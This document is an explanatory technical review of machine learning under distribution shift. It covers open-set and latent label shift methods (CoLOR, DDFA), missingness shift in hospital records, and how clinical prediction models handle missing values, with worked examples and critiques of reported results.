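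In a simulation with three known classes and a new one, all normally distributed, PULSE overestimated one known class's share by 12.5% of its true value, while the new method's average errors were 1% or less. This comparison favours the new method, since the researchers generated the data from a model that satisfies its assumption. Their more informative test, on real data, uses 20 features of mobile phones in four price ranges, with the most expensive range as the new class. The new method classified 94.5% of phones correctly and PULSE 78.9%. PULSE estimated the new class's share at 38.8%, close to the true 40%, but estimated one known class's share at 36.8% when it was 20%. It is less clear whether the shape assumption would hold for images. Liu and colleagues suggest using features from a pretrained network, and leave high-dimensional features to future work.

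Another difficulty arises if the known classes change in appearance, as they do under relaxed label shift. In the two-input example, we inferred that a new class made up 20% of the data because the known class had to produce both inputs equally often. If the known class could have changed to produce one input 40% of the time and the other 60%, there might be no new class.

*Open-Set Domain Adaptation Under Background Distribution Shift* (Chaudhari, Wald and Saria, 2025) proves that anchor regions cannot resolve this. For any algorithm, there is a problem that satisfies strong positivity and has a perfect classifier, but on which the algorithm's expected error is at least a half. The paper instead assumes separability, and that every target input from a known class could also have come from the source. Any target input that could not have come from the source therefore belongs to the new class.

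Their method, CoLOR, looks for a detector that flags as much of the target as possible while flagging less than 1% of the source. They tested it on photographs and product reviews, creating the shift by changing, for example, the mix of positive and negative reviews within each product category. Chaudhari and colleagues report that it outperformed existing methods and still worked well when the new class was a small part of the target, where other methods tended to do poorly. This matters in practice because a new disease, for example, is usually rare when it first appears.

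### No labels at all

In latent label shift, no class has labels. Roberts and colleagues assume several unlabelled populations that contain the same classes in different proportions. The learner knows which population each input came from and how many classes there are, but has no labelled example of any class. As in label shift, the distribution of inputs within each class is assumed to be the same in every population.

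The usual way to find classes without labels is to group inputs that look alike. This can fail badly with butterflies, because a caterpillar looks more like the caterpillars of other species than like its own adult form. Roberts and colleagues propose grouping inputs whose frequencies change together. If one kind of caterpillar is common where a certain butterfly is common and rare where it is rare, the two probably belong to the same species.

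Suppose that there are two species and two sites, with equally many photographs from each site. The first species makes up 80% of the photographs at site 1 and 30% at site 2. A photograph of this species then comes from site 1 with probability

0.8/(0.8 + 0.3) = 0.73,

whether it shows a caterpillar or an adult. For the other species, with 20% and 70%, the probability is 0.2/(0.2 + 0.7) = 0.22. A domain discriminator trained to predict the site would therefore give both life stages of the first species a score of 0.73 and both stages of the other a score of 0.22, without having seen a species label.

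This depends on the ratio of caterpillars to adults within each species being the same at both sites. If someone photographed site 1 in spring and site 2 in late summer, caterpillars of both species could be more common at one site than the other, and the method might separate life stages after all.

### The link with topic models

A topic model takes a collection of documents and tries to recover their topics from the words alone. It treats each document as a mixture of topics, and each topic as a fixed set of word frequencies. Roberts and colleagues showed that latent label shift has the same mathematical form when there are finitely many possible inputs. Populations correspond to documents, inputs to words and classes to topics. In both problems,

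p_d(x) = Σ p(x|y) p_d(y),

where d is the population and the sum runs over the classes y. The left side is observable. The task is to split it into two unknown factors, the appearance of each class and its share of each population.

Many splits are possible in general, but earlier work on topic models found conditions that leave only one. Every topic needs an anchor word, a word that occurs in no other topic. There must also be at least as many documents as topics, and the topics' proportions must be linearly independent across documents. If two species always occurred in a fixed ratio, no method of this kind could separate them.

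Roberts and colleagues extended the result to continuous inputs such as images, with anchor regions in place of anchor words. Their proof uses a perfect domain discriminator, which gives the same output to every input in a class's anchor region and to no other input. Each anchor region therefore maps to a single point that can serve as an anchor word. The data then determine the class proportions in every population and the best classifier for each, but not the names of the classes.

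### DDFA and its results

Their algorithm, DDFA, is named after its four steps:

1. **Discriminate.** Train a network to predict which population each input came from.
2. **Discretize.** Cluster the network's outputs, using at least as many clusters as there are classes.
3. **Factorize.** Count how often each cluster occurs in each population, and split this table into two tables with no negative entries. One of them holds the class proportions.
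4. **Adjust.** Use the proportions to turn the network's output for an input into class probabilities, and correct these for the population it came from.

In the butterfly example, a blurred photograph with a score of 0.475 lies halfway between 0.73 and 0.22, so across both sites it is equally likely to show either species. If it came from site 1, the last step raises the probability of the first species to 0.73/(0.73 + 0.22), or about 0.77.

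Roberts and colleagues compared DDFA with SCAN, which groups images by visual similarity. They created the populations by sampling from labelled image collections, and measured accuracy under the best possible matching of discovered groups to true classes. On CIFAR-20, which has 20 classes, the accuracies in percent were:

| Populations | Difference in class proportions | SCAN | DDFA |
|---|---|---|---|
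| 20 | Sharp | 44.5 | 80.7 |
| 20 | Moderate | 43.2 | 58.2 |
| 20 | Slight | 43.8 | 35.5 |
| 30 | Sharp | 45.3 | 86.8 |
| 30 | Moderate | 43.6 | 68.7 |
| 30 | Slight | 43.9 | 51.7 |

DDFA identifies classes only from the differences between populations, so it performs worse when those differences are small. Adding more populations partly compensates for this.

FieldGuide-2 contains photographs of two species of butterflies or moths, both as caterpillars and as adults. With two populations whose class proportions differed sharply, DDFA reached 94.7% accuracy and SCAN 58.9%, not far above the 50% expected from guessing. When the proportions were similar, the gap shrank, with DDFA at 67.6% and SCAN at 60.1%. On ImageNet-50, where the 50 classes are easier to distinguish by eye, SCAN did better than DDFA in five of the six settings.

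Roberts and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is not like for like. SCAN does not use the population labels, so these results mainly show how much information those labels provide. DDFA also relied partly on visual similarity in these experiments, because its network started from weights learned by SCAN or by SCAN's first training stage. With random starting weights, DDFA's accuracy on CIFAR-20 with 20 sharply different populations fell from 80.7% to 54.9%, and with moderately different populations it did worse than SCAN.

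The identifiability theorem does not cover the algorithm as used in practice. A trained network's outputs are noisy, so it maps an anchor region to a cloud of points instead of a single point, and Roberts and colleagues have no guarantee that the clustering step will find these clouds. They also chose some of DDFA's settings by checking accuracy on CIFAR-10 and a similar dataset, which requires labels that a real user would lack.

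## When record-keeping changes: missingness shift

In the settings so far, the populations differed, either in their mix of classes or in what the classes looked like, but sometimes only the records differ. Zhou and colleagues met this problem while working with a regional healthcare provider. Of 121,329 adults tested for COVID-19, only 40.5% had a vaccination on record, although between 75.7% and 90.3% of the region's adults had received at least one dose. Many people probably got their shots at a pharmacy or a football stadium, and the hospital never received the records.

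If the provider added a question about vaccination to its intake form, the recorded vaccination rate could double overnight with no change in anyone's health. A model trained on the old records would then receive different inputs for the same kind of patients.

In missingness shift, the true features and the outcome have the same joint distribution in the source and the target, but features go unrecorded at different rates in the two populations. An unrecorded value appears as a zero. Only the source records include outcomes. The aim is to predict the outcome from the target's incomplete records with the lowest possible squared error.

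### What a zero means

Suppose that 80% of patients are vaccinated and the old form records half of the vaccinations. Then 40% of records have a one and 60% have a zero, and two thirds of the patients with a zero are vaccinated. If the new form records every vaccination, no patient with a zero is vaccinated. Assuming that vaccination protects against severe illness, the risk of severe illness among patients with a zero rises, though no individual's risk has changed. This violates covariate shift, which requires the probability of the outcome given the input to stay the same. It also violates label shift, because the share of severely ill patients with a recorded vaccination changes when the form does.

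The problem becomes easier if the records include missingness indicators, which show whether each value was observed. "Vaccinated", "not vaccinated" and "unknown" are then three different inputs. With these indicators, Zhou and colleagues proved, missingness shift reduces to covariate shift if values go missing either independently of everything else about the patient or for reasons that depend only on features that are always recorded, such as age. If staff instead skip the question when a patient is too ill to answer, "unknown" is a sign of severe illness, and it stops being one when the hospital changes its policy.

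Hospital records often lack such indicators, so Zhou and colleagues focused on the case without them. They assume underreporting completely at random, meaning that each feature has its own probability of going missing, regardless of the patient's other features, the outcome or which other values are missing. These missingness rates are unknown and may differ between source and target. In a yes-or-no feature, a "yes" can turn into a "no" but never the reverse.

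### The cost of not adapting

Suppose two features are copies of the same quantity, the outcome equals that quantity plus noise, and missing values are recorded as zero. In the source, the first copy is missing 90% of the time and the second 10%. The best linear predictor gives them coefficients of 0.11 and 0.99, so it relies almost entirely on the second. If the target has the opposite rates, the second copy is zero for at least 90% of patients, and the predictor gives little weight to the first. As the two rates approach 100% and 0%, the predictor's error in the target approaches the variance of the outcome, which is the error from predicting the average outcome for everyone.

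It can also do much worse than that. Suppose that

y = 3x₁ + x₂ + noise, with x₂ = −3x₁ + other variation,

where x₁, the noise and the other variation are independent, with a mean of zero and a variance of one. The two effects of x₁ cancel, so the variance of y is only 2. With complete source data, a linear model correctly learns the coefficients 3 and 1. If the target never records x₁, the model's prediction is just x₂, and nothing cancels the −3x₁ inside it. The mean squared error is 10, five times the error from predicting the average. The best coefficient for x₂ alone would have been 0.1. Replacing both 3s with a larger number makes the ratio as large as one likes.

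### Relative missingness rates

Zhou and colleagues proved that the complete data could be recovered if the missingness rates were known, but the observed data generally do not determine those rates. If 25% of records show a vaccination, half of all patients may be vaccinated with half of those vaccinations missing from the records, or a quarter may be vaccinated with nothing missing. For yes-or-no features, estimating the rates is a PU learning problem, which would require something like an anchor region to solve.

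The ratio between the two populations is another matter. Let q be the true share of patients for whom a feature is nonzero, and let mₛ and mₜ be its missingness rates in the source and the target. The observed nonzero shares are (1 − mₛ)q and (1 − mₜ)q, and q disappears when we divide one by the other. The relative missingness rate is

r = 1 − (1 − mₜ)/(1 − mₛ) = 1 − (target nonzero share)/(source nonzero share).

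If a feature is nonzero in 45% of source records and 30% of target records, r = 1 − 30/45 = 1/3. The true share of nonzero values could be 90%, with missingness rates of 1/2 in the source and 2/3 in the target, or it could be 60%, with rates of 1/4 and 1/2. In both cases, a third of the nonzero values that would be recorded in the source are missing in the target.

We can therefore adjust the source data by setting a third of its nonzero values to zero at random, which lowers their share from 45% to 30%. Once we do the same for every feature at its own rate, the source records have the same distribution as the target's. They also still have their outcomes attached, so any kind of model can train on them.

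The adjustment fails when r is negative, because the target then records the feature more often than the source does. Matching the target would require restoring the source's lost values, and nobody knows which of its zeros are lost values. In the vaccination example, if the old records are the source, the rise in the recorded rate from 40.5% to 80% would give an r of about −0.98. As a stopgap, Zhou and colleagues treat negative rates as zero, which leaves those features unchanged. They call this an improper adjustment.

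### A formula for linear models

For linear models, there is an exact solution whatever the sign of r. Least-squares regression needs only two things from the data: the average product of each pair of features, and the average product of each feature with the outcome. The unlabelled target records supply the first. The second requires outcomes, so it has to come from the source, but losing a fraction r of a feature's values at random shrinks its average product with the outcome by the same fraction. The target coefficients are therefore

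βₜ = Mₜ⁻¹ [(1 − r) ⊙ cₛ],

where Mₜ is the matrix of feature products in the target, cₛ is the list of feature-outcome products in the source, and ⊙ means multiplying element by element.

The formula in the main text of *Domain Adaptation under Missingness Shift* has r where the formula given here has 1 − r. That must be a mistake, because the appendix derives (1 − mₜ)/(1 − mₛ), which is 1 − r. With no shift, r is zero, so the printed formula would make every coefficient zero.

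In the example with two copies, 1 − r is 9 for the first feature and 1/9 for the second. The formula therefore turns the source coefficients of 0.11 and 0.99 into 0.99 and 0.11, which are the correct target coefficients.

The remaining difficulty is estimating r from a finite sample. Zhou and colleagues derived an error bound that is inversely proportional to the share of source examples in which the feature is nonzero, so features that are rarely recorded in the source are the hardest to adjust.

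### Results when the assumptions hold

Zhou and colleagues first tested both adjustments on simulated data resembling the two examples above. The table gives the squared error on the target divided by the variance of the outcome, so always predicting the average outcome gives an error of 1. XGBoost is a widely used program that combines many decision trees.

| Model | Redundant features | Confounded features |
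|---|---|---|
| Linear, trained on target labels | 0.178 | 0.206 |
| Linear, unadapted | 1.259 | 1.103 |
| Linear, closed-form adjustment | 0.186 | 0.209 |
| Linear, random zeroing | 0.473 | 0.492 |
| XGBoost, unadapted | 0.166 | 0.475 |
| Neural network, unadapted | 0.184 | 0.321 |

(The noise in these simulations must have been smaller than the paper states. With redundant features, the stated noise would make any score below 0.8 impossible.)

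The formula removes nearly all of the linear model's excess error. Random zeroing does less well because one of the two features has a negative r in these tests. Zeroing removes most values of the well-recorded feature but can't restore the missing values of the other, so the model trains on data in which both are usually missing.

With redundant features, however, unadapted XGBoost does better than the adjusted linear model. The quantity behind the two copies is always zero or one in this simulation, so a one in either copy means the quantity is one, whatever the missingness rates. If both copies are zero, the right prediction depends on how often both are missing, and swapping the two rates doesn't change that. So the best flexible predictor is the same in the source and the target, which is a peculiarity of this example. With confounded features, unadapted XGBoost has more than twice the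 error of the adjusted linear model.

Zhou and colleagues tried a standard imputation program, which predicts missing values from the other features, but it did not help. Without indicators of which values were missing, the program had to treat every zero as missing, so it overwrote the true zeros as well. With redundant features, the resulting linear model scored 1.002.

The gains were smaller in semi-synthetic tests, which took real features from census, bank marketing and thyroid data, generated outcomes as a linear function of the complete features, and then removed values at random. On the bank data with arbitrary missingness rates, the formula reduced the linear model's error from 0.480 to 0.442, compared with 0.433 for a model trained on target labels. Random zeroing matched or improved on the unadapted model for every dataset and type of model when no feature had a negative r. When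 some features had a negative r, random zeroing made XGBoost worse on all three datasets, raising its error on the thyroid data, for example, from 0.352 to 0.381.

### Two real hospitals

The only test with naturally occurring differences used eICU, a database of intensive-care records from many American hospitals. Zhou and colleagues predicted death within 48 hours at two hospitals with 3,006 and 2,663 patients, training the model at one and testing it at the other. AUROC is the probability that a model gives a higher risk score to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen one who survived, so random guessing would score 0.5.

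| Linear model | AUROC, hospital 2 to 1 | AUROC, hospital 1 to 2 | Squared error, 2 to 1 | Squared error, 1 to 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on target labels | 0.713 | 0.601 | 0.103 | 0.121 |
| Unadapted | 0.593 | 0.576 | 0.143 | 0.122 |
| Closed-form adjustment | 0.540 | 0.556 | 0.439 | 0.373 |
| Random zeroing | 0.555 | 0.511 | 0.142 | 0.196 |
| Imputation (predicts the average) | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.089 | 0.090 |

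The unadapted model ranks patients best in both directions, although some of the confidence intervals overlap. The closed-form adjustment does far worse on squared error, which it is meant to minimise. Even the models trained on target labels have a higher squared error than predicting the average, so linear regression was already not working well here.

Zhou and colleagues explain that the hospitals probably differ in much more than record-keeping. They may treat different kinds of patients, and doctors may order tests depending on a patient's condition, which would violate the assumption of underreporting completely at random. In their data, the share of patients recorded as African American is 14.1% at one hospital and 7.1% at the other, and the share in a neurological intensive-care unit is 19.4% and 31.5%. These differences are presumably in the patients themselves, but the method would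 treat them as differences in recording, as if the second hospital had lost half of its records of African American patients.

The test therefore can't show whether the method fails in practice or was applied where its assumptions are false. A fairer test would use records from a single hospital just before and after it changed its form. Zhou and colleagues name this as the situation where the method might be useful, but they had no such data.

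### Should a model use the pattern of missing values?

Medical data are rarely missing completely at random. *Methods for Addressing Missingness in Electronic Health Record Data* points out that how often staff measure something tends to depend on how abnormal they expect it to be. A missing test result is therefore evidence about the patient that a model could use.

*Prediction with Missing Data* (Catoire, Genuer and Proust-Lima, 2026) distinguishes two probabilities that a model might estimate. One is the probability of the outcome given the observed values alone, and the other also takes into account which values are missing. Its example is a model that predicts brain injury from the use of blood thinners. Patients with a brain injury may be unable to say what medication they take, so an injury is more likely when the answer is missing.

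Using the pattern of missing values gives more accurate predictions as long as the pattern keeps its meaning. It is also easier to do correctly, because the pattern is available for every patient along with the observed values, whereas ignoring it requires assumptions about why values are missing. But if the pattern changes meaning after deployment, the resulting errors may cancel the gain in accuracy. Catoire and colleagues give the example of blood-oxygen readings, which staff may omit for trauma patients who look stable. If staff began taking the reading routinely, a missing value would no longer suggest that the patient was stable. A correct estimate that ignores the pattern would not be affected.

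This limits the usefulness of the reduction to covariate shift. Under Zhou and colleagues' conditions, the indicators separate true zeros from missing values but carry no further information about the outcome. When missingness is itself a sign of the outcome, the indicators are more useful for prediction, but those conditions fail.

Catoire and colleagues compared methods on 678 trauma patients in Bordeaux, of whom 147 had severe injuries. Blood-oxygen status was missing for 32.7% of the severely injured and 13.7% of the others. Fitting a separate model for each pattern of missing data gave a Brier score, the mean squared error of the predicted probabilities, of 0.165. Multiple imputation, which fills each gap several times with plausible values and combines the results, scored 0.228 without missingness indicators and 0.299 with them. The separate models scored best, but they barely improved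 on the 0.170 that comes from predicting the overall rate of 21.7% for every patient, and both versions of imputation did worse than that. The study did not test what happens when the pattern of missing data changes.

Missing indicators can also cause practical problems. *Imputation and Missing Indicators for Handling Missing Longitudinal Data* describes a possible feedback loop in which clinicians who know that ordering a test affects the risk score change their decisions about when to order it. Models with indicators also need regular monitoring and revision because the factors behind doctors' decisions change quickly.

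Another option is to train models to rely less often on missing values. In *Prediction Models That Learn to Avoid Missing Values*, Stempfle, Matsson and colleagues (2025) add a training penalty for each prediction that depends on a missing feature. In one example, an ordinary decision tree for diagnosing cognitive impairment starts with an MRI result that 77% of patients lack. The penalised tree starts with a cognitive test and uses the MRI result only for patients who score poorly, who generally have one. The AUROC falls only from 0.74 to 0.73. But Stempfle and colleagues assume that missingness follows the same distribution in training and use. If the clinic stopped scanning patients with low scores, the tree would depend on missing values again.

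### Should development and deployment handle gaps the same way?

Earlier advice on clinical models mostly left out the possibility that the reasons for missing values might change. *Imputation and Missing Indicators for handling missing data* (2022), for instance, assumes that these reasons are the same in validation and deployment. Tsvetanova, Sperrin and colleagues (2025), in *Compatibility of Missing Data Handling Methods*, allowed them to change between development and validation. They simulated 600 scenarios, each with 100,000 patients for development and another 100,000 for validation.

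Tsvetanova and colleagues base their recommendation on whether the deployed model will accept incomplete records. If it will, developers should handle missing values the same way in development, validation and deployment. If it will require complete records, they should use complete data or multiple imputation that takes the outcome into account. QRISK, a widely used model of cardiovascular risk, mixes the two approaches. Its developers used multiple imputation, but in deployment it replaces missing values with averages. Tsvetanova and colleagues suggest that separate models would be better.

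Part of this result is true by construction, because they measured validation bias as the difference from the deployment method's own performance on the validation data. They also assume the validation data represent the patients on whom the model will be used, so the simulations don't cover changes after validation. When the reasons for missingness changed between development and validation, refitting the imputation models to the new data reduced the bias but didn't eliminate it.

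Handling missing values consistently is also not enough by itself, because the model has to change when the rates of missingness change. In the example with two copies of a feature, missing values became zeros in both populations, and the unadapted predictor was still close to useless.

Changing missingness can also lead developers to pick the wrong model. In *The Effect of Missingness-Pattern Mismatch on Method Selection for Time-Series Classification*, Zhao, Yuan and colleagues (2026) chose among three classifiers on 64 public time-series datasets, using validation data whose gaps were either scattered or in one continuous block. When the test data had the other kind of gap, the chosen classifier's balanced accuracy (its average accuracy across classes) was 1.14 percentage points lower than if the two had matched. The loss was negligible with 5% of values missing and reached 2.46 points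 with 30% missing. Most of the overall loss came from validating on blocks and testing on scattered gaps, while the loss in the other direction was too small to distinguish from chance.
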